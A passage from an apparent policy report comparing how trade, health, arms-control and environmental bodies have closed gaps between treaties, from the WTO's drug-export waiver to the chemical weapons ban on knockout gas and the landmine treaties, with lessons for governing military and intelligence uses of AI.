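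The ministers asked for a solution by the end of 2002. The United States blocked a draft that December because it wanted to limit the diseases covered, and members agreed on a waiver on 30 August 2003. In December 2005 they decided to make the waiver a permanent amendment, Article 31bis, which took effect in January 2017 after two-thirds of members had accepted it. The amendment binds only the members that have accepted it. Trade β Blog's *Is it time for WTO members to rethink how ratifications work?* (2023) notes that Côte d'Ivoire had the amended agreement while neighbouring Ghana had the old one. Ghana could still rely on the waiver, so the difference was mostly formal.

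Under the system, the importing country tells the WTO which drug it needs and how much. Unless it is a least developed country, it also confirms that it lacks the capacity to make the drug. If the drug is under patent there, it issues a compulsory licence. The exporting country then issues its own licence for exactly the quantity requested. The manufacturer must publish details of the shipment and give the product distinctive packaging or colouring, where this is feasible and does not raise the price much. These steps are meant to stop cheap drugs from being diverted to rich markets. Because each export licence covers only the quantity requested, a new order needs a new licence.

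The system has one known use, an order from Rwanda. In 2004, Canada passed a law to apply the waiver, and Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity, asked Canadian companies to make a pill combining the HIV drugs zidovudine, lamivudine and nevirapine. The generic manufacturer Apotex developed one, and Canadian regulators approved it in 2006. Rwanda notified the WTO in July 2007 that it planned to import 260,000 packs. That September, Canada licensed Apotex to export 15.6 million tablets, enough to treat about 21,000 people for a year.

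Apotex still had to win Rwanda's public tender, which it did in 2008 at about 20 US cents a tablet. It shipped roughly 7 million tablets in September 2008, five years after the waiver and 14 months after Rwanda's notice, and a similar number a year later. Apotex said it would not go through the process again unless Canada simplified the law. A bill to simplify it passed the House of Commons in March 2011 but died in the Senate when an election was called.

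### Why governments hardly used it

In Rwanda's case, the licence took about two weeks from Apotex's application. Much of the five years went on passing the law, developing the pill and getting it approved, and some of that work would have been necessary under any rule. Campaigners blame the procedure, but the stronger complaint is about incentives. A generic company had to pay lawyers and regulatory staff to sell one fixed quantity to one small buyer, with no assurance of a second order.

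A simpler explanation is that most countries had a better source in India, which did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005. Its manufacturers could export older drugs without a compulsory licence, so Article 31(f) did not apply to those exports. When Brazil overrode the patent on the HIV drug efavirenz in 2007, it bought copies from India. Indian companies also made the three-drug combination that Apotex sold to Rwanda, so even the system's only use did more to show that it could work than to supply a drug Rwanda could not get elsewhere.

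India now grants patents on new medicines, which should have made Article 31bis more important, but voluntary licences have met much of the need instead. The Medicines Patent Pool, a UN-backed body founded in 2010, negotiates permission for generic companies to make newer HIV drugs for most poor countries. Defenders of Article 31bis argue that patent owners agree to such licences partly because governments could otherwise issue compulsory ones. That is plausible, since Brazil won price cuts by threatening compulsory licences, but those threats did not depend on the Article 31bis export system. Companies also had reputations to protect and few sales to lose in the poorest markets.

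Low use alone cannot show whether a rule has failed or is unnecessary. Cases in which a government wanted to use the system and could not are more informative. In 2021 Bolivia notified the WTO that it needed 15 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, and a small Canadian company, Biolyse, offered to make a version of Johnson & Johnson's. The Canadian government had to add the vaccine to a list in its patent law before anyone could apply for a licence, and did not do so. Biolyse may well not have delivered even with a licence, because a vaccine maker also needs cell lines and technical knowledge. But Canada's domestic law blocked the order even though Bolivia had followed the WTO's procedure.

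### COVID-19 vaccines and the Pandemic Agreement

In October 2020, India and South Africa proposed suspending patents, trade secrets and other rights on all products used against COVID-19 for as long as the pandemic lasted. In June 2022, WTO members agreed to something much narrower, closer to an adjustment of Article 31(f). For five years, eligible developing countries may license COVID-19 vaccines without the patent owner's consent and export any share of what they make. Members never agreed to extend the decision to treatments or tests, and it does not oblige companies to share technical knowledge.

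No government is known to have used the decision, which expires in June 2027. Vaccine supply already exceeded demand when members adopted it, so it probably came too late to matter. Opponents of the original proposal had said that the obstacle was production capacity, not patents. The surplus does not settle that argument, because manufacturers expanded capacity under the existing rules but took two years to do it, while poorer countries waited.

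WHO has also addressed the same problem through rules on genetic resources. A company needs a virus sample, or at least its sequence, to develop a vaccine. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu because companies were using them to make vaccines that it could not afford, and it cited its sovereign rights under the biodiversity convention. WHO's members responded in 2011 with a non-binding framework for pandemic influenza. Under the framework, a company that wants samples from WHO's laboratory network must sign a binding contract promising, for example, to reserve some of its vaccine for WHO in a pandemic. Manufacturers also help pay for the network, with a target of US$28 million a year.

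The Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, would extend the idea to other diseases. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their output of vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half of that as a donation. The Assembly left the details to an annex on pathogen samples and sequence data. States cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and 60 states must then ratify it before it enters into force. Its cautious text on patents reaffirms the flexibilities in TRIPS and encourages companies to transfer technology on mutually agreed terms. The United States took no part in the final negotiations and left WHO in January 2026.

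### Rules without users

| Case | Did a forum accept jurisdiction? | Did it adopt a rule? | Did behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples of plants and other organisms | Yes, FAO and the biodiversity convention | Yes, binding since 2004 for pooled crops and 2014 under Nagoya | In part; users sign contracts, but the crop fund has received little from them |
| Digital sequence data | Yes, the biodiversity convention | Voluntary rates only | Hardly; three companies have paid |
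| Origin of genes in patent applications | Yes, WIPO | Treaty of 2024, not in force | Too early to tell |
| Drugs for countries without factories | Yes, the WTO in 2001 | Yes, in 2003, permanent since 2017 | One known use, though many countries obtained generics in other ways |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Yes, the WTO | Yes, in 2022, for five years | No known use |
| Pathogens and pandemic products | Yes, WHO | Influenza framework of 2011; Pandemic Agreement not in force | For influenza, yes; companies sign contracts and pay |

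The influenza framework did better than the others mainly because a manufacturer must sign a contract accepting its obligations before it receives the virus from WHO's laboratories. Users of the data covered by the Cali Fund already have it for free. Many scientists oppose restricting access because charging for a database would also slow ordinary research. The influenza framework has the same weakness, since its contracts cover samples and a company working from a published sequence may not need to sign one.

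Article 31bis has no comparable point of control. It allows a supplier in another country to act but gives the supplier and its government little reason to do so. The third step of the test is probably too harsh on it, because a patient in Kigali cares whether the drugs arrive, and for HIV they mostly did. The value of Article 31bis would be clearer for a new drug that was patented in every country able to make it and whose owner refused to license it. Bolivia's request came close to that situation, and the system produced no doses.

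## How has arms control dealt with uses its treaties missed?

WHO's influenza framework works because its laboratories hold viruses that companies want. Arms control has a similar advantage with many weapons, since governments can count missiles, inspect chemical plants and stop crates at a border. Its treaties have still missed some uses, including police use of knockout gas, smuggling by private traffickers and the sale of spying software to repressive governments. Whether the remedies for these gaps would work for AI depends largely on how much they relied on physical objects, because anyone with a copy of a program can make another.

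### A ban defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties, defines chemical weapons by their intended use rather than by a list. Under Article II, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty's implementing body, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A water company may store tonnes of chlorine to disinfect a city's supply, but an army that fills bombs with chlorine has chemical weapons. The treaty's lists mainly determine what governments must declare and what inspectors check. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not yet on the lists. The attack still broke the treaty, and the parties added the Novichoks to the lists the next year.

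The Chemical Weapons Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for purposes that include medicine, farming, research and "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". It defines riot control agents, such as tear gas, as chemicals whose effects disappear soon after exposure ends, and forbids their use as a method of warfare. It does not define law enforcement. Some governments read the exception as covering little more than tear gas, while others thought it might allow police to use stronger chemicals.

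In October 2002, Russian special forces pumped an aerosol into a Moscow theatre where Chechen gunmen were holding hundreds of hostages. This ended the siege, but 125 people died. British scientists later tested clothing from two survivors and urine from a third. *Analysis of clothing and urine from Moscow theatre siege casualties* (2012) reports that the aerosol contained carfentanil and remifentanil, two powerful anaesthetics, and attributes the deaths to the aerosol combined with inadequate medical care.

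According to Jakob's *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, Switzerland formally raised the issue at a review conference in 2008, and Australia and the United States later joined it. Their case relied heavily on a 2018 report by the OPCW's scientific advisers. It found that drugs acting on the central nervous system can have a very low safety margin when released as an aerosol, because the cloud spreads unevenly, people react differently, and the drug has to work fast. In a crowded hall, a dose strong enough to incapacitate a gunman before he can fire could easily kill a child beside him.

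On 1 December 2021, the OPCW's member states adopted the *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which states that such use "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". Consensus was impossible, so Switzerland asked for a roll-call vote (Switzerland, 2022), and the decision passed by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW* (Quinn, 2022) lists China and Russia among the opponents.

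Opponents objected that the decision was in effect an amendment. A single vote against an amendment defeats it, whereas ordinary decisions need only a two-thirds majority. According to TASS, Russia's envoy added that the decision did not name the chemicals it covered, and that about 10,000 such substances have uses in farming, medicine and elsewhere. That complaint is weak, because the decision concerns only aerosols for law enforcement and leaves other permitted uses alone. The procedural objection is more serious. If a majority can settle what an exception means, a state that accepted the treaty because of the exception has less protection than it thought. Supporters could answer that the treaty had always required the types and quantities of chemicals to fit the purpose, and that police cannot safely control the dose people receive in a theatre. The parties to the London dumping treaties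 had taken a similar step when they interpreted those treaties to cover ocean fertilisation.

The decision leaves part of the gap open. According to Quinn, the ICRC and Bradford University want it extended to other ways of delivering these drugs, and to toxic chemicals that act on other parts of the body. Its effect on behaviour is also hard to see, because the only large-scale use before it was the Moscow siege and there has been none since.

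The chemical treaty bans use by both soldiers and police, with an exception for law enforcement, so a government that wants to use a chemical on its own citizens has to fit it within the exception. But the CCW applies only in armed conflict, so a police force never has to justify an autonomous drone under it. A treaty modelled on the chemical ban would prohibit any machine from using force on people without a human decision, except for purposes the parties had listed. The drafters would need to word a police exception tightly, because it took 19 years after the Moscow siege to settle one question about the chemical version. They would also have to deal with unclear cases, since the Arms Control Association's *Perilous Paths* points out that law enforcement can shade into counterinsurgency and low-level conflict.

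Experts at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons declined to define autonomous weapons by purpose, which an army could misdescribe. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids that problem by covering all toxic chemicals unless the holder shows a permitted purpose. It also lets inspectors compare what they find with what the holder says. A factory with far more of a chemical than its customers could use would have to explain the excess. Inspectors could not check software this way, because one copy can do as much harm as a thousand.

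### A duty imposed on every state

The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons bind the states that join them, but they were less clear about what governments had to do about private smugglers. In February 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad through a network of traders. A new treaty could have taken years to negotiate. Instead, on 28 April 2004, the Security Council unanimously adopted a resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it impose duties on all UN members.

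The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) bars every state from helping non-state actors obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It also requires states to adopt and enforce laws against non-state actors making, acquiring or moving such weapons, to secure related materials and to control their export. The resolution does not alter states' duties under the three treaties on these weapons or the responsibilities of the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

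Several governments objected that the Council was acting as a legislature. India broadly supported the draft, but Nambiar (2004) complained in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India* that the Council was increasingly taking on "legislative and treaty-making powers" that the Charter had not given it. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, voted in favour after three revisions. Its ambassador, Akram (2004), said in *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* that the Council "cannot legislate for the world". He pointed out that it has only 15 members and could never enforce disarmament against the five permanent ones, which have both nuclear weapons and a veto.

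Akram said the sponsors had answered this by presenting the resolution as a way to address a "gap" in international law and by leaving each state to write its own legislation. He hoped that treaties would soon relieve the Council of its "exceptional responsibilities". The committee that monitors the resolution was supposed to last no more than two years, but the Council has kept renewing it, most recently until 2032.

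By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted a first report on their measures, and 157 had named a contact point, according to What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing from a service that follows the Council. But just 39 states had sent the 1540 Committee voluntary action plans, 48 in total. Only six of the committee's nine expert posts were filled, and its members disagreed about how much freedom the experts should have. A full review is due by December 2027.

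The reports show that most governments have accepted the duty on paper, but they cannot show whether a customs officer would recognise a centrifuge part, or whether terrorists would have acquired such weapons without the resolution. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) said at the outset that the resolution created law much faster than a treaty could, but its effect would depend on whether states carried it out.

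Resolution 1540 may already cover some dangerous AI. A terrorist group that develops a biological weapon breaks the laws that the resolution requires states to pass, whether or not an AI model helped. The "related materials" that states must secure also include technology on national control lists that could be used to design such a weapon. On a plausible reading, a government that put a model with that ability on its list would then have to secure it and control its export. Those measures could work while the model sits on the developer's servers, but not after the developer publishes it.

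The Security Council is much less likely to pass a resolution of this kind on military or intelligence uses of AI. In 2004 the permanent members were regulating smugglers, but they could veto a text that would bind their own armies and spies, which are responsible for most of the important uncovered uses.

### Human rights tests for arms sales

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, took rules from human rights law and the law of armed conflict and made them part of export licensing. Article 6 forbids a sale if the government knows at the time of approval that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other sales, Article 7 requires the government to assess the risk that the arms would help someone commit serious violations, and to consider ways to reduce it, such as guarantees from the buyer. If an "overriding" risk remains, the government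 must refuse. The treaty does not define "overriding", so two governments can reach opposite decisions about the same buyer.

Studies have found more change in laws than in sales. GCSP's *Prohibitions and Export Assessment*, a paper from a Geneva security institute, examined national rules and policies but not governments' sales decisions. It found that parties generally implement the prohibitions, and that exporting states apply nearly identical criteria on serious violations, though they carry out the assessments in many different ways. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says the treaty has prompted many new or stronger national regulations, but that it is arguably too early to judge the wider effect.

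Part of the difficulty is that many parties were already careful. Social Europe's *Arms exports and human rights* (2023) recounts that EU members had agreed on eight export criteria in 1998, so some exporters joined an Arms Trade Treaty that was weaker than their own rules. Álvarez Martínez, a researcher at the University of Manchester, suggests that the treaty's universal approach may have to give way to smaller agreements among the largest exporters and importers. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank that opposes the treaty, argues that it has constrained only Western democracies, and that China, which joined in 2020, has gone on arming repressive governments. India and Russia have stayed out of the treaty, as has the United States, which accounts for around two-fifths of the world's major arms exports.

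The record on reporting is also mixed. Nijs (2026), in *Status of Reporting*, a presentation by an official of the treaty's secretariat, counted 118 parties in August 2026. Of the 115 that owed a report on their 2025 trade, 70 (61%) had submitted one. The rate for 2015 was 72% at the same stage and eventually reached 87%, so the 2025 rate should rise too. The growth in secrecy is clearer, as governments withheld 8% of the 2015 reports from the public and 30% of the 2025 reports.

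Courts have given the rules some force. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel, in a case brought by three campaign groups, according to the Stimson Center. The Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the decision belonged to the government, but told it to reassess the licence and kept the exports suspended in the meantime. The case relied on EU export rules as well as the treaty, so it does not show what the treaty could achieve alone.

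NTI lists the treaty's eight weapon categories, and none of them is software. Parts count only if a buyer could assemble a complete weapon from them. Governments also assess a sale under the treaty only once, at export. A government might approve a drone that needs a human pilot, and a year later the manufacturer could send an update that lets the drone choose its own targets.

### Lists, and clauses that catch what they omit

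After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists found a French firm's internet monitoring system in Libya, and researchers traced spyware on Bahraini activists' computers to a European supplier. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added two entries to their export control lists, one on systems that monitor internet traffic and one on "intrusion software", meaning code that evades a device's defences to take data or run commands from outside.

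The drafters tried to spare ordinary users by leaving intrusion software itself off the list. They controlled the products that create, deliver or operate it and the "technology" for developing it. In export law, technology includes know-how, so a researcher who found a flaw in a phone and emailed the details to a manufacturer abroad might have needed a licence. Such reports often include working code that exploits the flaw, since that is the easiest way to prove the flaw exists.

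The new controls soon caused harm. In 2015 they led HP to withdraw from a Tokyo contest in which researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them. That year the US Commerce Department proposed an even broader version, then dropped it after companies and researchers sent hundreds of mostly hostile comments. Wassenaar's members corrected the entry in December 2017 by exempting vulnerability disclosure and cyberattack response and by narrowing the software it covered. The United States put its own version into effect only in 2022.

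The entries did give governments some power over the trade. In 2016 Italy revoked the general licence that had let Hacking Team, a Milan spyware firm, export to many countries without separate approval. But exporters of a listed item only need a licence, which their government can choose to grant. Israel, for example, licensed exports of NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to governments that used it against journalists.

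The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation added a catch-all clause, Article 5, for surveillance tools that are not on any control list. An exporter needs a licence if its government tells it that a tool is or may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. An exporter that learns of such a purpose through its own checks must tell the authorities, which decide whether to require a licence. The clause would have been useful before 2020, when Amnesty International reported that European firms had sold surveillance tools, including facial recognition, to Chinese public security bodies.

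Article 5 covers only tools "specially designed" for covert surveillance. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines say that facial recognition may qualify if it can analyse stored video, which brings in some software that the Wassenaar lists omit. A general-purpose model that can also recognise faces probably would not qualify. The clause also depends on what the exporter knows, so a firm that barely checks its customer may have nothing to report, although governments may require exporters to report grounds for suspicion too. A developer who publishes a model for anyone to download has no particular buyer to check.

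### Treaties made outside a blocked forum

States tightened the CCW's landmine rules in May 1996 but did not ban the mines. That October, at a conference in Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return in December 1997 to sign a ban. Negotiators adopted the text in Oslo under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it. The cluster munitions treaty followed a similar course. After a CCW conference failed to agree on negotiations in November 2006, Norway started a separate process, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

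About 160 states joined the landmine treaty and about 110 joined the cluster munitions treaty, but the United States, Russia, China and India joined neither. The landmine treaty has still changed what many armies do. Its parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to well under half that by 2013. Even the United States hardly used such mines for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. New wars have since pushed casualties above 6,000 a year. Russia has laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and landmines in 2024.

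The cluster munitions and landmine treaties are now losing members where the threat of attack is greatest. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February, all citing the danger from Russia. The landmine treaty did not allow Ukraine to leave in the middle of a war, so in July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations, a step the treaty does not mention and several parties disputed. Russia belongs to neither treaty, and these governments were no longer willing to give up the weapons while it kept them.

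The landmine treaty is relevant to autonomous weapons because it bans mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" but permits those that a soldier sets off by hand. In a crude sense, it therefore forbids leaving the decision of when to kill someone to a device. The cluster munitions treaty partly takes the opposite approach. It exempts certain munitions with a few heavy submunitions if each submunition can detect and engage a single target and the munitions meet other safeguards. Its drafters saw better targeting by the munition as a protection for civilians.

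States that wanted a ban on autonomous weapons after the CCW's weak outcome in November 2026 could copy the Ottawa method, but destroying stockpiles would do less to keep parties from reversing course. A party to the landmine treaty that changes its mind has to buy or build new mines, which takes months or years, while a party to a ban on autonomous weapons could keep its remotely piloted drones and install the software to make them autonomous in an afternoon.

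### What would suit software that can be copied

| Response | Did a forum accept jurisdiction? | Did it adopt a rule? | Did behaviour change? | Fit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-based chemical ban, applied to knockout drugs | Yes, after a dispute over the police exception | Yes, in 2021, for aerosols only | Unclear; large-scale use was already rare | Good for banning uses, poor for inspection |
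| Resolution 1540 | Yes, the Security Council in 2004 | Yes, binding on all states | Laws and reports, yes; smuggling, unknown | Good for unreleased models and private actors |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Yes, for eight weapon categories | Yes, in force since 2014 | National rules, yes; sales, only in some cases | Poor, because it covers hardware and tests a sale once |
| Wassenaar entries and Article 5 | Yes, among members and in the EU | Yes, in 2013 and 2021 | Some firms lost licences; research suffered until the repair | Fair for custom tools and online services, poor for published models |
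| Landmine and cluster munition treaties | Yes, in new treaties | Yes, for their parties | Yes, widely, though some parties have left | Fair for weapons that target people |

Rules on possession and transfer lose most of their force once a model is public, so rules on use are more promising. A ban on a purpose applies to every copy of a program, including copies nobody knew about when states wrote the ban, and states do not have to update a list when a new model appears. Controls on sellers remain useful where a customer needs the seller's servers, updates or technical staff, because the seller can withdraw them. Much of today's military and surveillance software depends on sellers in this way, but these controls cannot stop an army from running a downloaded model on its own computers.

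A ban on use needs a way to prove a breach afterwards. Chemists were able to identify the gas used in the 2002 Moscow theater siege from survivors' clothes and urine, without the Russian government's help. A body or a crater seldom shows whether a person or a program chose the target, so investigators would depend on logs that the attacking army controls. A purpose-based rule on AI would therefore have to require armies to keep those logs and give outsiders a way to obtain them. Armies would probably resist these requirements more strongly than the ban itself.

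## Which coordination mechanisms have closed gaps?

The table compares fifteen attempts by governments to close gaps between forums, from amending a neighbouring treaty to sharing an office. The first thirteen come from climate, trade, intellectual property and arms control. The last two are milder mechanisms that leave every mandate unchanged. The third column gives the furthest step reached: a forum accepts jurisdiction (1), it adopts a rule (2), or behaviour changes (3). The years run from the first formal proposal, or the event that prompted it, to the adoption of a rule, and exclude any later wait for ratification.

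| Mechanism | Case | Step reached | Years to a rule | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amending or reinterpreting the nearest treaty | HFCs, under the ozone treaty | 3, probably | 7 (2009–2016) | 23 of 198 parties |
| Amending or reinterpreting the nearest treaty | Ocean fertilisation, under the London treaties | 2, in non-binding form | 1 for the resolution, 6 for the amendment | All but nine parties, for the amendment |
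| Referring to another body or its standards | Food safety, from the WTO to Codex | 3, where it was politically easy | 8 (1986–1994) | The EU, on hormone-treated beef |
| Referring to another body or its standards | Aviation emissions, from Kyoto to ICAO | 2 | 19 (1997–2016) | China, India and Russia, until 2027 |
| Referring to another body or its standards | Shipping emissions, from Kyoto to the IMO | 2, in part | 29 so far for a fuel standard or price | The United States and oil exporters oppose the main rule |
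| Waiver | Conflict diamonds | 3, for rebels' diamonds | 3 (2000–2003) | Hardly any producer |
| Waiver | Drugs for countries without factories | 2, with one known use | 2 (2001–2003) | Almost every country it was meant to help |
| Duty imposed by the Security Council | Private trafficking in weapons of mass destruction | 2; effect on smuggling unknown | Under 1 (2004) | No state can; eight had sent no report by March 2026 |
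| Catch-all clause | EU controls on surveillance exports | 2 | 5 (2016–2021) | Exporters outside the EU |
| Catch-all clause | Knockout drugs, under the chemical weapons ban | 2; effect unclear | 13 (2008–2021) | Ten states voted against, including China and Russia |
| New treaty outside the forum | Landmines | 3 | 1 (1996–1997) | The United States, Russia, China and India; five parties have left |
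| New treaty outside the forum | Cluster munitions | 3 | 2 (2006–2008) | The same four; Lithuania has left |
| Contract as a condition of access | Influenza viruses | 3 | 4 (2007–2011) | Firms that work only from published sequences |
| Joint administration | Three chemicals conventions | None | No rule; 5 to a joint head (2005–2010) | The United States |
| Information exchange | Biodiversity conventions | None | No rule sought | The United States, from the main convention |

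### Speed and membership

The quickest rules came through procedures that did not need the objectors' agreement. The landmine treaty took only about a year, partly because it left out the largest armies. The Security Council acted within months. Its Resolution 1540 covered every state, but it dealt with smugglers, and none of the five permanent members vetoed it. The two slowest attempts were those in which the Kyoto Protocol referred a problem to another body without a deadline.

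Even within one forum, treaty amendments can take effect quickly or slowly. In 2006 the parties to the London Protocol agreed to allow the storage of carbon dioxide beneath the seabed, a change that Gehring and Oberthür (2008), in *Interplay*, trace to the influence of the climate treaties. The amendment altered only an annex, and annex changes bind every party that does not object in time, so it took effect in about three months. The 2013 amendment on ocean fertilisation also changes the treaty's articles, so it still needs more acceptances to take effect. Governments that want to close a gap by amendment would benefit from checking a treaty's amendment procedure before choosing it.

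Most of the attempts in the table dealt with rule gaps, where a forum already had a plausible claim to the subject. Strict mandate gaps are rarer. Genetic resources on the high seas, which no forum governed, were a clearer example than any in the table, and states agreed on a treaty only in 2023, seventeen years after a working group first met. The table is therefore less informative about AI in intelligence work than about autonomous weapons.

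### Deference between organisations

Treaty changes are rare, and much everyday coordination takes the form of deference. Pratt (2018), in *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes*, measured deference in more than 2,000 policy documents from 16 organisations working on counterterrorism, 10 on intellectual property and 6 on election monitoring. The documents cover periods of 15 to 25 years.

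Pratt graded references from one organisation to another on a scale with five grades. A passing mention on an unrelated matter scored one, and a stated intention to coordinate scored three. The top grade, deference, required an organisation to explicitly accept another's authority on an issue. In 2002, for example, the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) declared that its members were carrying out the measures in the Security Council's counterterrorism resolutions. In an average year, an organisation deferred to any given other organisation in about 6% of its documents.

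Organisations that deferred to each other were more likely to write rules on separate parts of the subject. Deference also followed power, as organisations with weaker members tended to defer to those with stronger ones. That result appears in all three statistical models that Pratt reports. The models use between 3,343 and 3,718 observations, each covering one organisation's treatment of another in one year. Two other results, which fit an efficiency explanation, appear in only two of the three models. Organisations deferred more to bodies that could take decisions more easily, and deference was more common between a body with binding powers and a body with technical expertise. The WTO and Codex are one such pair.

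The General Assembly has deferred to the CCW on autonomous weapons, even though the Assembly can take decisions more easily. This is an exception to one of these tendencies, but a single exception does not refute a statistical pattern.

Pratt's study examined which organisation's rules prevail, but did not test whether the organisations together covered the whole subject. Two bodies that defer to each other and specialise could still leave a use that neither covers. An earlier version of the work, Pratt's *Regulatory Coordination and Division of Labor in International Regime Complexes* (2015), looked at when organisations coordinate at all. They were more likely to do so when they shared several members, had strong institutions of their own, and worked in a field with one large central body. But strong institutions also made organisations less adaptable and less likely to divide the work.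 Without coordination, two bodies can duplicate work, as when APEC and the ASEAN Regional Forum each held workshops on cyberterrorism in Asia in 2011 and early 2012.

Creating another forum can also weaken the existing ones. The theory Pratt developed with Henning implies that a new forum for a neglected use of AI is safer if it does a job that no existing forum does. Pratt's *Race to the Bottom* (2018) makes the same point about differentiation.

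### Helpful and harmful interactions

Oberthür and Gehring's research project identified 163 cases in which one international or EU institution affected another in ways that mattered for the environment. Most of the cases were helpful, and only about a quarter were clearly disruptive. Most of the disruption was an unintended side effect. They conclude that earlier studies had concentrated on conflicts because those were politically more visible, a focus that can give the impression that divided governance usually goes badly.

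Governments also acted together far more often after a harmful interaction than after a helpful one, and in about 30% of cases they did not build on a helpful effect when they could have. This is probably because people react more strongly to losses than to gains, and because a conflict produces aggrieved parties who press for change. A gap may attract even less attention than a missed opportunity, because the people it harms often have no forum in which to complain.

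The project's contributors chose which institutions to study, so the percentages don't come from a random sample. By design, the collection also includes only cases in which two institutions affected each other. It is good evidence that overlapping institutions often help one another, but it is not direct evidence about subjects that none of them handles.

### Informal bodies and private rules

Treaties and formal organisations make up a shrinking share of global governance. Over about three decades, the number of informal organisations of governments, such as the G20, rose from 27 to at least 72, networks of national regulators from 25 to 141, and public–private partnerships from 63 to 435. Some political scientists call a field that mixes all these types a hybrid institutional complex, and expect it to behave differently from a regime complex made of treaties.

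Proponents of dividing work among different types of body expect fewer rival claims to authority, because each type takes the work that suits it. They also expect an informal ranking to develop, as in financial regulation, where the Financial Stability Board coordinates separate networks for banks, securities and insurance. The argument rests on examples and still needs testing. Proponents also warn that a soft-law body can reduce the pressure to write a treaty, or draw authority away from an existing one. A gap could then look closed only because a forum discusses the subject every year.

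Private organisations sometimes write the rules. In the 1990s, companies had no common way to count their greenhouse gas emissions. In *Private Standards in the Climate Regime*, Green (2020) explains that developed countries' disagreement over emissions trading delayed official work on the problem, and that the climate treaty's secretariat was too weak to be an obvious choice to write a standard. The World Resources Institute and a business association, the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, published the Greenhouse Gas Protocol in 2001. Most large companies that report emissions now use it.

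The forest case went less well. Governments left the 1992 Earth Summit without a forest treaty, and the next year environmental groups and timber businesses founded the Forest Stewardship Council to certify well-managed forests. Most of the forests it has certified are in Europe and North America, while the worst deforestation is in the tropics. Landowners who profit from clearing forest have little reason to ask for a certificate.

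In *Unbundling the Regime Complex* (2012), Auld and Green use cases from climate, fisheries and tropical commodities to argue that private bodies not only respond to gaps but can also redefine a problem, spread public rules, or keep a policy idea in use until governments are ready for it. The published version (2016) describes four such mechanisms and concludes that private rules can make a regime complex better at solving problems.

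The Greenhouse Gas Protocol filled a gap and succeeded partly because companies wanted a common way to measure emissions, but it did not require anyone to emit less. Private bodies have even less power over armies and intelligence services, which do not need a certificate to operate.

### The joint chemicals secretariat

Several treaties cover hazardous chemicals, each dealing with part of the problem. The Basel Convention of 1989 covers hazardous waste and its movement between countries. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 requires exporters of listed chemicals to obtain the importing country's informed consent, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001 restricts or bans chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. Until the mid-2000s, each had its own secretariat and meetings.

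Talks about closer links began after a 2002 summit, according to UNEP and FAO, the UN agencies that host the secretariats. IISD's *Building an Effective Future Proof International Chemicals and Waste Regime* reports that once the secretariats shared a location in Geneva, Switzerland proposed a joint head for all three in 2006, with support from Norway and Senegal. The parties refused but agreed to set up a working group. It had 45 party representatives, 15 from each treaty, according to BRS Conventions' *History of the Synergies Process*.

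The working group's main method was to put the same text to each treaty's parties. The three conferences adopted substantively identical decisions between June 2008 and May 2009, according to Stakeholder Forum's *Lessons Learned from Creating BRS Synergies* (2026). In February 2010 they met simultaneously in Bali, and BRS Conventions' *History of Joint Managerial Functions* traces the joint head to the decisions they took there. They met simultaneously again in 2013 and have held their ordinary meetings back to back since 2015, according to BRS Conventions' *Ordinary and Simultaneous Extraordinary Meetings of the Conferences of the Parties*.

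Each treaty kept its own mandate and decision-making power, which is probably why the parties eventually accepted the plan. A country with three chemicals officials can now send them to one round of meetings, and the joint secretariat's staff can notice where the treaties fit together badly. But the secretariat cannot overrule a party that objects to a rule.

Coordination on mercury has had mixed results. Mercury is covered by a fourth treaty, the Minamata Convention of 2013, which has its own secretariat. EnviroNews Nigeria reports that in 2025 the Basel parties agreed to align their guidelines on mercury waste with Minamata's thresholds, and that the conferences adopted a framework for cooperation between the two secretariats. At the same round of meetings, the Rotterdam parties failed to agree on listing mercury, although the treaty's scientific committee had recommended it. They will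 discuss it again in 2027.

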